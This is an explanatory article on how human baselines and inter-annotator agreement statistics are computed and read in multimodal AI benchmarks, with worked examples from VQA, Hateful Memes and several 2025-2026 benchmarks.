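# Human baselines for multimodal AI benchmarks, and what agreement between annotators can show

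## What a human baseline is and how agreement is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. A multimodal benchmark draws on images, video or sound as well as text. For example, a task may be to count the people in a photograph or explain why someone in a video falls silent. Papers that introduce such a benchmark usually report a human score beside the models' scores, and readers use the comparison to judge whether AI has reached "human level". Many also report a statistic on how often the people who labelled the data agreed with each other, as evidence that the labels are sound.

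Papers often confuse the gold label, the human baseline and agreement, partly because one group of people can supply all three. The gold label is the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. The human baseline is a score that people get on the benchmark, reported for comparison with AI models. Agreement is the extent to which annotators, the people who label or answer the items, give the same label to the same item. Agreement doesn't establish whether a label is correct, because annotators can all choose the same wrong label, or half of them can miss a gold label that is right.

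### Where the numbers come from

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They divide annotation into four stages. First, a team designs the task by picking the data, writing guidelines and deciding what counts as one item. It then recruits and trains annotators and collects their labels. Next, it checks quality, usually by measuring agreement or by comparing the labels with a small set of expert labels. Last, it repairs or discards weak labels and adjudicates, which means settling on a final label for each item. This last stage produces the gold label. Harvey and colleagues call a label "silver" if it is only the pooled vote of several annotators, and keep "gold" for labels that a team treats as the truth, often because experts supplied them.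 Benchmark papers seldom keep this distinction, and a model loses the same credit for disagreeing with either kind of label.

Some gold labels don't need annotators. For *ReactionBench*, Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of people reacting to videos. In one task, a model sees a reaction and picks which of four moments the viewer was watching. The synchronised recording shows which answer is correct. In another task, the model ranks how strong the reactions were, and the gold label is the average of human ratings on a scale from 0 to 3, with at least three ratings per moment from a pool of eight raters. Unlike a wrong answer in the first task, a ranking that differs from the gold label may just reflect a different opinion from the raters'.

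*Aligned Machine* (2026) tests whether models judge the similarity of texts and images as people do. Its gold label is the option most annotators chose. All annotators agreed on only 28.8% of the pairs. On another 46.9%, a majority but not all agreed. The rest were ties, for which a model gets half a point.

A human baseline needs a separate round of work in which people answer the questions without seeing the answer key. *PsycheMME* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 questions about videos of social situations. AI agents proposed the questions and answers, five researchers with psychology backgrounds reviewed them, and a question went into the benchmark only if all five approved it. For the baseline, five annotators independently answered the same 300 randomly chosen questions. Of their 1,500 answers, 1,279 (85.27%) matched the answer key.

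Five reviewers accepted every gold label, but people who answered from scratch missed about 15% of them. One reason is that accepting a proposed answer is easier than finding it. Errors in the gold labels may also explain some of the misses. If 5% of a benchmark's gold labels are wrong, a person who never errs scores about 95%, and the score alone cannot distinguish a careless annotator from a bad label. Hu and colleagues also report a "human-judge agreement" of 90.13%, which is the rate at which psychology experts endorsed an AI system's grading decisions on the models' explanations. The experts saw each decision before giving their view, so this figure also measures acceptance and is not comparable with agreement between people who label independently.

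*STRIDE* (2026), a benchmark on whether the movement of crowds fits a text description, separately reports two figures that other papers merge. Annotators matched the benchmark's answers on 80% of the questions and matched each other on 66%. The second figure is expected to be lower, because two people who each independently match the benchmark's answers 80% of the time will both match them on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions. They will also occasionally pick the same wrong answer, which raises their expected agreement slightly. The 66% therefore adds little information beyond the 80%.

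### What "human performance" can mean

Researchers have to choose how to combine the annotators' answers into a single human score. Papers tend to discuss this choice only briefly, though it can change the score by ten points.

*HEART-Bench* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a text-only benchmark, shows how a human baseline depends on the way it is calculated. Four psychology undergraduates answered 150 multiple-choice questions about what a fictional character would do. The average student got 80.8% right. At least three of the four students chose the right answer on 82.0% of the questions. Taking the group's most common answer to each question gives a score of 91.3%. The best model reached 64.0%, below all three figures. A model at 85% would have been above the first two and below the third, so whether it exceeded "human performance" would have depended on which figure the paper reported.

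The experts who settled the gold labels saw each character's full personality profile, while the students, like the models, saw only a selection of the character's memories. Some of the students' errors were probably due to this missing information.

A score computed from the most common answer of several people is a majority-vote baseline. Its advantage over the average person is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose five people answer a question with two options, independently, and each is right 80% of the time. The vote is right when three, four or five of them are right:

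10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94

The group scores 94% though no member scores above 80%, because voting removes scattered slips. This result depends heavily on the assumptions that errors are independent and that all questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that 60% of the questions are trivial and the other 40% are coin flips for everybody. Each person still scores 80% on average, but now the vote also scores 80%, because the majority is right only half the time on the hard questions. Voting can also make shared mistakes worse. On questions where each person is right only 40% of the time, a vote of five is right about 32% of the time.

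The best score in the sample is another possible baseline, but it is unreliable because the maximum tends to rise with the number of people tested. If scores in a population follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of five people will score about 82 on average and the best of a hundred about 95. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They propose instead to test a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. They would then report what share of these people the system outperforms. This replaces the single human score with a distribution, but it costs far more than testing a few undergraduates.

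A percentile baseline can also be less transparent. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), 517 people recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, explored small grid worlds and solved problems about them. Each participant worked on only five problems, and each problem received 20 attempts. The paper's "human" score on each problem is the 80th percentile of those attempts. The stated reason is that low scores often reflected low effort, which is plausible for paid online work. But the resulting baseline combines good attempts by different people, and perhaps nobody in the sample would have matched it across the whole set.

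The ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks count a task as solvable by humans if at least two people solved it. If ten people try each task and each has a 30% chance of solving it, about 85% of the tasks will count as human-solvable, even though the average person fails 70% of them. The rule is a sensible way to filter out broken or impossible tasks, but as a baseline for a single model, it sets a very different bar from average human accuracy.

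Readers can interpret a human baseline only if the paper explains how the researchers measured it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for papers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what resources they had during the test. Papers should also explain their choice of human score if it is neither a mean nor the measure used for the model. None of these requirements is specific to chemistry or biology.

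### How precise a human score is

A human score comes from a sample, so it would come out differently if the researchers ran the study again. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate from a sample and the true value. If a share p of n independent answers is correct, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 4 percentage points for 100 answers and 2 points for 400. In roughly 95% of such samples, the measured accuracy falls within two standard errors of the true value.

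Most baselines break the assumption of independence, because several people answer the same questions. In the study by Peng and colleagues, four students gave 600 answers in total. If these were independent, the 95% interval around 80.8% would be about 6 points wide. The paper's interval is 11.5 points wide (74.8% to 86.3%), close to the 12.6 points that the formula gives for 150 answers. People tend to get the same hard questions wrong, so a second, third or fourth answer to a question adds much less information than the first.

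A human baseline samples questions and it also samples people. For m people who all answer the same k questions, the squared standard error of the average score is approximately

SE² ≈ (variance between people) / m + (variance between questions) / k + (remaining variance) / (m × k)

Only adding more people can shrink the first term. If people's true abilities differ with a standard deviation of 10 points, a sample of five leaves an uncertainty of about 4.5 points, no matter how many questions each person answers. Some well-known baselines use fewer than five people per subject.

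The confidence intervals in papers often leave this term out. Zhao and colleagues state that their intervals hold for their fixed pool of annotators, so the intervals account for the sampling of videos but not of people. They add that their human reference is not a ceiling for models. Hu and colleagues' five annotators scored between 84.33% and 86.67%, but this narrow range is better evidence about those five than about how much other people would differ on the same questions.

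### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is observed agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. In an invented example, annotators A and B each look at 100 images with captions and decide whether each caption fits its image.

| | B: fits | B: does not fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fits | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| A: does not fit | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

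They agree on 45 + 25 = 70 images, so observed agreement, written Pₒ, is 0.70. Some of this would happen even if neither had looked at the images. Chance agreement, Pₑ, is the agreement to expect if both kept their label frequencies but labelled independently of the item. A chooses "fits" 70% of the time and B 50% of the time, so they would both choose it on 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of the images, and both reject the caption on 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. That makes Pₑ = 0.50. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, rescales observed agreement against this level:

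κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

The two annotators achieved 40% of the agreement possible beyond chance. Kappa is 1 when they always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. Kappa also depends on prevalence, the share of items that truly belong to a category.

Cohen's kappa handles two annotators. Fleiss' kappa, from 1971, handles more, provided that every item gets the same number of labels. Let there be N items with n labels each, let nᵢⱼ be the number of annotators who gave item i the label j, and let pⱼ be the share of all labels in the data that are j. Then

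Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

P̄ = (1/N) Σᵢ Pᵢ

Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ²

κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pᵢ is the share of pairs of annotators who agree on item i. If three annotators split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so Pᵢ is 1/3. We now calculate chance agreement, Pₑ, from the pooled labels, regardless of who gave them. In the caption example, 120 of the 200 labels are "fits", so Pₑ = 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.375, a little lower than Cohen's.

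Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between labels that different annotators gave to the same item. Dₑ is the average distance between any two labels in the whole data set. For unordered categories, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they differ. For ratings on a numerical scale, it can be the squared difference, so the distance between 2 and 3 is 1 and the distance between 0 and 3 is 9. Alpha can be calculated for any number of annotators, even when some labels are missing, so it is popular in projects where no annotator labels every item. In the caption example, Dₒ is 0.30 and Dₑ is 2 × 120 × 80 / (200 × 199) = 0.482, which gives an alpha of 0.378.

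Alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ even with two annotators, unordered labels and no missing labels. In the example, kappa is 0.400 and alpha is 0.378 on the same table. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, incorrectly states that the two are mathematically equivalent under these conditions. They differ here because A accepts captions far more often than B. Cohen's formula calculates chance agreement from each annotator's own label rates, which lowers chance agreement and so raises the score. Alpha pools the labels, so the difference in rates lowers the score. With two annotators, alpha approaches Scott's pi, an older coefficient than Cohen's, in large samples. Fleiss' kappa reduces to Scott's pi with two raters, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes. In practice, the gap between kappa and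 alpha is small unless the annotators use the labels at very different rates.

This slip does not affect James's practical advice. The right measure depends on the type of label, the number of annotators and whether any data are missing.

| Measure | Annotators | Labels | Gaps in the data | Basis of chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Unordered | Skips incomplete pairs | None |
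| Cohen's kappa | Two | Unordered; a weighted version suits ordered labels | Not allowed | Each annotator's own label frequencies |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more, same number per item | Unordered | Not allowed | Pooled label frequencies |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Any, with a suitable distance | Allowed | Pooled label frequencies, corrected for small samples |

A paper should state which distance its alpha uses, because the choice matters. *STRIDE* reports 66% agreement between annotators and an alpha of 0.698. For unordered labels, alpha cannexceed observed agreement on the same data, because Dₑ is never larger than 1. So either *STRIDE* uses a distance that counts near misses as smaller disagreements, or the two figures come from different data or different averaging.

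Pooling annotators changes agreement scores just as it changes accuracy. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models' labels first with those of each of three human coders and then with the coders' majority vote. Alpha was 0.08 higher on average against the majority vote, with the same texts and model labels. By the same logic, a gold label that averages several raters can still be reliable when alpha between single raters is low. Zhao and colleagues report an alpha of 0.357 for their ratings of reaction strength, which is poor for a single rater, but their gold label averages about 4.6 ratings per moment. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a mean of k ratings as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the correlation between single raters. Using alpha as r gives a reliability of about 0.72 for their gold label.

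Researchers often describe such numbers in words, using a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. On this scale, agreement below 0 is "poor", 0 to 0.20 is "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch gave no evidence for the cut-offs, so the scale is only a convention. For alpha, many social scientists follow a stricter convention, relying on data when alpha is at least 0.800 and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between 0.667 and 0.800.

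No fixed scale for interpreting kappa can work for every task, because kappa depends on the number of labels as well as on the annotators. Suppose two people are each right 85% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the wrong labels. Their kappa is 0.49 ("moderate") with two equally common labels and 0.69 ("substantial") with ten, although their accuracy is the same.

Agreement scores have sampling error too, so a kappa of 0.58 from 50 items could easily be 0.65 in a second sample. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, studied which confidence intervals suit Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. The radiology review recommends using their software to calculate intervals by bootstrapping, rather than using formulas that assume very large samples. Bootstrapping redraws the items at random many times and recalculates the coefficient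 each time.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and validity is how well it captures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid. Agreement between annotators is evidence about reliability, but papers routinely offer it as proof that the labels are correct.

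Annotators can agree for bad reasons, such as a shared misreading of the instructions or a shared shortcut like judging sadness from the corners of the mouth. Pursuing agreement can also make labels less valid. One person Harvey and colleagues interviewed had worked on a team that labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Labelling sentence by sentence led to disputes about whether an interrupted exchange counted once or three times, so the team switched to longer passages, expecting better agreement. A stereotype that a lawyer repeated several times in an exchange then counted only once, although repetition helps sway a jury. Several interviewees said they knew that high agreement does not imply correct labels but pursued it anyway because reviewers expect it.

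*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment with AI models in place of human annotators. Five models graded summaries, health answers and dialogue, once with the original grading instructions and once with clarified ones. The clarified instructions raised the models' agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, but did not raise their agreement with human graders. Judged by alpha alone, the new instructions would have looked like a clear improvement.

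Evidence of validity has to come from outside the agreement score, and Harvey and colleagues describe several forms. Face validity is whether a sample of the labels looks right; nearly all of their interviewees check this, but few write it down. Content validity is whether the guidelines cover the whole concept. Convergent validity is whether the labels correlate with other sound measures of related things, and predictive validity is whether they predict what they should. Discriminant validity is whether the labels are free of things they should not contain. Some language benchmarks lack discriminant validity, since a model can predict from an example which annotator wrote it.

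Low agreement is just as easy to misread. Harvey and colleagues trace annotation problems to five sources: annotator error, ambiguous instructions, items with too little information, questions that depend on personal values, and annotators from the wrong population, such as an AI system where the task calls for human preferences. Retraining annotators helps with their errors but not with an image too blurred to judge. Yet some managers treat every disagreement as an error and refuse to pay for the work. Giving an annotator the same items again some weeks later is one way to tell the causes apart. If the answers stay the same and still differ from those of colleagues, the annotator probably holds a different view. If they change, the annotator was closer to guessing. Only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research report this check.

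## Human accuracy on VQA, computed from agreement between crowdworkers

*VQA* (visual question answering; Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced one of the first large benchmarks of questions about images. For years researchers compared their systems with its human score, which measures how well crowdworkers' answers agree with each other.

The team took 204,721 photographs from an existing collection and had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, write three questions about each. It asked them to stump a "smart robot" with questions that any human could easily answer from the picture. Ten other workers then answered each question with a brief phrase, usually a single word. The ten answers together serve as the gold label, and nobody chose a single correct answer from among them.

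### The scoring rule

An answer earns

score = min(number of workers who gave that answer / 3, 1)

An answer gets full marks if at least three workers gave it, 0.67 if two did and 0.33 if one did. Before comparing answers, the scoring program converts them to lower case, turns number words into digits and removes punctuation and articles. After that, only exact matches count, so "happy" does not match "joyful".

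In an invented example, ten workers answer the question "What colour is the shirt?" Five write "white", three write "tan" and two write "off-white". A model that answers "tan" matches three workers and gets full marks under the simple rule.

For the published scores, Agrawal and colleagues score a model against nine workers at a time, leaving out each of the ten in turn, and average the results. They do this because a worker can be compared only with the nine others. For "tan", three of the ten rounds leave out a worker who wrote "tan", which leaves two matches and a score of 0.67. The other seven rounds have three matches and a score of 1. The average is (3 × 0.67 + 7 × 1) / 10 = 0.9. In general it equals min(0.3 × matches, 1), counting matches among all ten workers, as *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out.

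| Answer | Workers who gave it | Score of a model with this answer | Score of each worker with this answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| white | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| tan | 3 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| off-white | 2 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| beige | 0 | 0.00 | – |

The workers' scores are lower for the rarer answers because a worker's own answer doesn't count as a match. This is fair to people, because an eleventh worker from the same pool, scored the way a model is, would get the same score on average as the first ten.

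### What the human score measures

Human accuracy on the shirt question is the average of the ten workers' scores, (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.67 + 2 × 0.33) / 10 = 0.77. This is 23 points below 100% because the workers described one colour in different ways, though perhaps none of them made a mistake.

Human accuracy on the real photographs was 83.30%. Agrawal and colleagues call this number "accuracy of human subjects" in a table and "inter-human agreement" in the text, and both names are correct. The AI Index (2021), an annual statistical report on AI, likewise cites the paper's section on inter-human agreement for details of human accuracy.

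Human scores depend heavily on how answers are worded. People scored 95.59% on questions that begin "what sport", 43.56% on those that begin "where" and 21.50% on those that begin "why". The "why" score is low because a reason can be phrased in many ways and two people rarely choose the same one, so it would be odd to conclude that people get four out of five of these questions wrong.

A second test supports this reading. On a random 3,000 questions, three new workers per question chose from 18 options instead of writing their own answers. For questions that call for neither yes or no nor a number, the average score was 84.64%, against 69.69% for written answers to the same questions. Giving people the wording removed about half of their apparent errors. (Some of the gain may be genuine help, since a list of options also rules things out.)

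The high score on yes/no questions, 95.77%, is even less informative. Suppose that all ten workers ignored the picture and flipped a coin. Each would need three matches among nine other coin flips for full marks, and would nearly always get them:

expected score = 1 − (1 × 1 + 9 × 2/3 + 36 × 1/3) / 512 ≈ 0.963

The three terms are the marks lost with zero, one and two matches. So workers who guessed at random would have scored about 96% for human accuracy, slightly above the real figure. The real workers clearly did look at the pictures, because if they had flipped coins, a program that always answers "yes" would also have scored about 96% on these questions, and it scored 70.81%. But the human score alone cannot rule out coin flips, because an answer needs only three matches out of nine for full marks, so both answers get full marks when the vote is evenly split.

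### How a model passed the human score

Models could do well on the first version of VQA without using the pictures. Since people wrote questions with the picture in front of them, they rarely asked about things that weren't there. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87%. They built VQA v2 by finding, for most questions, a similar picture with a different answer. They collected ten new answers for each new picture and kept the same scoring rule. The accuracy of a model given only the questions dropped from 48.21% on the old data to 41.40% on the new.

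The human score on VQA v2 is 80.83%. *Achieving Human Parity on Visual Question Answering* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2021), from a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reports a system that scored 81.26%. The overall margin is 0.43 percentage points, but it varies widely by type of question.

| Type of question | People | Alibaba's system |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 95.48 | 93.55 |
| Number | 81.29 | 72.01 |
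| Other | 67.97 | 72.67 |
| All | 80.83 | 81.26 |

The system scored below people on yes/no questions and well below them on number questions. It scored higher only in the "other" category, where people lose the most marks over wording. Yan and colleagues also sorted 1,000 questions by the ability they require. On the 74 that involve reading text in the image, such as on a sign or a shirt, people scored 76.62% and the system 52.03%.

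Some of the system's advantage was real knowledge. For example, it was better than crowdworkers at naming dog breeds and furniture styles. But unlike the workers, it had also learned from 4.4 million worker answers, and for most questions it chose from a fixed list of 3,129 frequent answers. It could therefore learn that workers tend to write "couch" rather than "sofa". A person answering a question couldn't know what the other nine would write and had no reason to try to match them.

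A model that always predicts the most common answer to each question will match or beat the human score on every question, because the human score is an average that includes workers who gave rare answers. In the shirt example, "white" scores 100%, while people average 77%. The model can reach 100% by predicting what most workers would say, even if it recognizes images no better than they do. This is the majority-vote advantage again, except that here a single worker is compared with a system trained to imitate the vote.

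The same rule can also give models too little credit. Mañas, Krojer and Agrawal (2023), in *Improving Automatic VQA Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, had five workers judge whether each of about 22,100 model answers was right. On 16% of the questions, at least four of the five accepted an answer that had scored below 0.5 under the VQA rule. One model got no credit for answering "american" when asked which country's flag was shown, because the reference answers were "usa" and "united states of america". The opposite error, a high VQA score for an answer that nearly everyone rejected, occurred on 1.7%. Some of the models had not trained on VQA's data, so they had not learned its usual phrasing and lost marks for their wording, as people do.

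"Human parity" on VQA means that a system's answers match crowdworkers' answers about as often as the crowdworkers' answers match each other. Reaching it in 2021 was a considerable achievement, but it doesn't show that the system understood pictures as well as a person does.

### Is agreement a ceiling for models?

A model can agree with annotators more than the annotators agree with each other, as the Alibaba result shows. Many researchers hold that this is impossible. They argue that if people agree on 80% of the items, no model can do better than 80%.

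*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) reports that Mayla Boguslav and Kevin Bretonnel Cohen had already found 20 such systems by 2017, described in six papers. The systems' tasks ranged from picking out medical terms in clinical notes to detecting lies. With help from a professional literature search service, Boguslav and Cohen also looked for evidence of the ceiling and found none. The belief in a ceiling still appeared in journal articles, university lectures and textbook slides.

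One group of researchers treated agreement between annotators as a ceiling on model scores, and collected a new set of word-similarity ratings because models had reached that ceiling on the old sets. If there was no ceiling, the old ratings might still have been useful.

The reason why the ceiling fails takes one line of algebra. Suppose that a share p of annotators would label an image "sad" and the rest "not sad", with p at least one half. Two random annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². A model that always answers "sad" agrees with a random annotator with probability p. The difference is

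p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

which is never negative. With p = 0.8, annotators agree with each other 68% of the time and with the model 80% of the time. Each annotator's deviations from the majority count twice when two annotators are compared, and only once when one of them is compared with a steady model.

Richie and colleagues tested whether this holds when the model learns from noisy labels. In their first experiment, two simulated annotators labelled items as positive or negative. Each item had one numerical feature, x, and each annotator chose "positive" with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), so their labels were nearly random when x was close to 0 and more consistent when it was further away. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled all 100 test items. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, learned from the training labels. Over 100 runs,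 the average Cohen's kappa was 0.16 between the two annotators and about 0.35 between the model and an annotator.

The second experiment made the task harder for the model. Annotators could have different thresholds for "positive", be more consistent, which raises their agreement, or rely on a second feature that the model never saw. The model could also answer with some randomness. Richie and colleagues ran 400 simulations for each of 54 combinations of these settings, and the model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 combinations. In the 27 combinations where the model answered without randomness, it lost only once, when the annotators were highly consistent, shared a threshold and relied most on the hidden feature.

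The difference between the two annotators' thresholds increased the model's lead, because the model learned a threshold between theirs and so was closer to each annotator than they were to each other.

The count of 46 out of 54 is weak evidence of how often real models beat agreement, because Richie and colleagues chose the settings so that both outcomes would occur. The simulated task was also very simple, and the model had the right mathematical form for it. But the claim that agreement is a ceiling covers all cases, so one sound counterexample refutes it. The simulations also suggest why people believe the claim. Across runs of the first experiment, the model tended to do better when annotators agreed more (a correlation of 0.48), and for decades most models were too crude to outperform the annotators.

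Agreement does set a limit, but on the annotators. Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive it for tasks that have a true answer which nobody can look up. Say that annotators are right with probability a on average. If one annotator being right makes it no less likely that another is right, then two of them are both right at least a² of the time. Whenever both are right they agree, so

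a² ≤ agreement, and therefore a ≤ √agreement

If annotators agree on 64% of the items, their average accuracy is at most 80%. (With few annotators this is an approximation; Xu and colleagues also give a stricter version.)

For models, they derive a lower bound on true accuracy, which is the model's agreement with the annotators' pooled label. The bound holds if, on items where the pooled label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true answer as to repeat the error. If a model's lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average annotator, even though nobody knows the true answers.

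Xu and colleagues applied this to two language benchmarks. On the first, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the annotators' accuracy was at most 96.0% by the stricter version, and the best model matched the pooled labels on 97.1% of the items. On the second, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, the annotators' accuracy was at most 90.4%, and the best model matched 91.9% of the pooled labels. After allowing for sampling error, the method gave only 62% confidence in the first result but over 99.9% in the second. When the task was to sort the film reviews into five grades, no model exceeded the upper bound on the annotators' accuracy.

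The condition on the model's errors is the weak point, because a model that learned from human labels may well have learned the annotators' shared mistakes, and its agreement with them would then overstate its accuracy. The conditions held when Xu and colleagues checked them on a task with known answers, in which ten crowdworkers and a model judged which colour or shape was most common in an image. But that model had trained on computer-generated images, presumably with exact labels, so it had no human mistakes to copy. The check is therefore little evidence that the conditions hold for models that train on annotators' answers, as most do. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true labels where possible.

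### When agreement does limit a test

Disagreement can still limit what a benchmark can show, most clearly when each item has only one noisy label. Suppose the questions have two options and each gold label is right 80% of the time, with random errors. A perfect model then scores about 80%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%, so a real gap of ten points shrinks to six. If the labels were right only half the time, every model would score 50%, whatever its true accuracy.

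The limit in this example is 80%, even though two such annotators would agree only 68% of the time. Pooling more annotators per item raises the limit, except on items where they share an error. If all annotators make the same mistake on 10% of the items, a perfect model scores 90% and a model that has learned the mistake scores 100%.

When annotators disagree because a question has no single right answer, the best possible score goes to whoever predicts the majority's opinion. A higher score then means that the answers match one annotator pool more closely, so calling it accuracy is misleading.

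A human score isn't an upper bound on model performance, but some researchers still call it one. *CrossCheck-Bench*, by Tian, Si and colleagues (2025), tests whether models can detect contradictions between pictures and text, such as a luxury logo beside a suspiciously low price. Tian and colleagues describe their human baseline, set by seven experts, as an "upper bound", and no model they tested beat it on any of the 15 tasks. But the team inserted the contradictions deliberately, so the correct answers don't depend on what the experts noticed. A model could therefore score 90% on the task where the experts scored 82.1%.

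The average human score also seems to be wrong. Tian and colleagues report 95.2%, but the 15 task scores in the same table average 91.9%. The models' averages that can be checked this way, such as GPT-4.1's 76.8%, are plain means of their task scores. Using 91.9% reduces the gap between the experts and the best model from about 18 points to 15.

### Reading a modest alpha

The source of disagreement matters if disagreement limits a test only in some cases. Five workers judged each answer for Mañas and colleagues, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.62 after low-quality work was removed, below the conventional minimum of 0.667. The workers earned $0.15 for ten judgements, or $0.20 on one benchmark whose questions sometimes needed fact-checking. At the lower rate, a worker would have to judge an answer every 7.4 seconds to earn the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour.

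Mañas and colleagues attribute the low alpha to noise in the data and to ambiguous questions and answers. To support this, they examined ten randomly chosen answers on which the workers had split three to two. In some cases the workers had been too lenient, and in others it was hard to say whether the answer deserved credit. The explanation is plausible, since many VQA questions are vague. But ten cases is a small sample, and all came from the most disputed answers, where ambiguity is most likely. Hurried work could produce the same alpha. Asking the same workers again, or paying another group more, would help to distinguish hurried work from ambiguity (a later section covers how pay affects accuracy).

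Because the study pools the five judgements, the modest alpha matters less than it seems to. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the pooled verdict has a reliability of about 0.89, though that figure would not reflect any leniency towards vague answers that all five workers share.

### Asking new people

Another weakness of VQA's human score is that the same ten people supply both the answers and the standard for judging them. If they all misread a question in the same way, they score 100%. Comparing their answers with those of people who had no part in making the labels can uncover such problems.

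Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, made this comparison for nine text benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations. They drew 30 items from each and recruited 117 people through Prolific at $15 an hour. Participants rated each possible answer from 0 to 100 and stated their confidence. On average, their responses matched the benchmark's gold label 69.7% of the time. Agreement with the label was 88% on simple ethical questions but 45% on judging whether a remark is supportive, where guessing would give 50%. Participants rated the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" 69 out of 100 for supportiveness on average, but its gold label is "unsupportive".

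With only 30 items per benchmark, each figure could easily be off by ten points or more, so the 45% is not clearly below chance. A mismatch also doesn't prove that the label is wrong. The people who wrote it may have seen the conversation around the remark or meant something narrower by "supportive". Still, a model that matched every gold label on these benchmarks would disagree with ordinary people on about three items in ten. Ying and colleagues conclude that on subjective questions, benchmarks should record how people's answers are distributed and test whether a model reproduces that distribution. They exempt tasks with an objective standard, such as proving theorems, because copying human errors there would not be desirable.

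## How to read the Cohen's kappa of the Hateful Memes benchmark

Hateful Memes, a benchmark from Facebook's AI research group, took its gold labels and its human score from different people, whereas VQA took both from the same people. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) report a Cohen's kappa of 0.684 between the annotators who labelled the memes, and an accuracy of 84.7% for the group who later took the test. Both figures describe the same task, so readers can check one against the other.

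The benchmark has 10,000 memes, each a picture with a short text. A model must decide whether each meme is hateful. Often neither the picture nor the text is hateful alone. One of the paper's illustrations has the words "love the way you smell today" over a photograph of a skunk.

### How the memes got their labels

Kiela and colleagues define hate speech as an attack on people because of characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. Attacks on terrorist groups don't count, and attacks on famous people count only if they concern one of these characteristics.

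The annotators came from a specialist company, not an online marketplace. They had four hours of training and then three trial rounds with feedback. The team started with more than a million images posted in public social media groups in the United States and filtered them down to about 46,000 candidate memes. Annotators rebuilt these with licensed stock photographs and dropped any meme whose meaning no photograph preserved. Other annotators then rated the new memes as 1 (definitely hateful), 2 (not sure) or 3 (definitely not hateful). The majority decided the label where agreement was good, and experts decided the disputed cases. If the experts disagreed too, the team discarded the meme.

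For each hateful meme, annotators then looked for the smallest change to the picture or the text that would make it harmless, such as replacing the skunk with roses. The benchmark includes these variants as non-hateful memes, so a model can't score well just by spotting suspicious words. The variants make up 40% of the 1,000 test memes. Half of the test memes are hateful, and an expert checked every test label. The best model in the paper scored 69.5%, about 15 points below the human figure.

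### What the paper leaves unclear

"The Hateful Memes Challenge" is careful work by the standards of the field, but its kappa is hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about how many ratings each meme received. It states that three annotators rated each meme and, in the next sentence, that the team collected five ratings per meme. Its example of a severe disagreement is a split of two against three, which requires five ratings.

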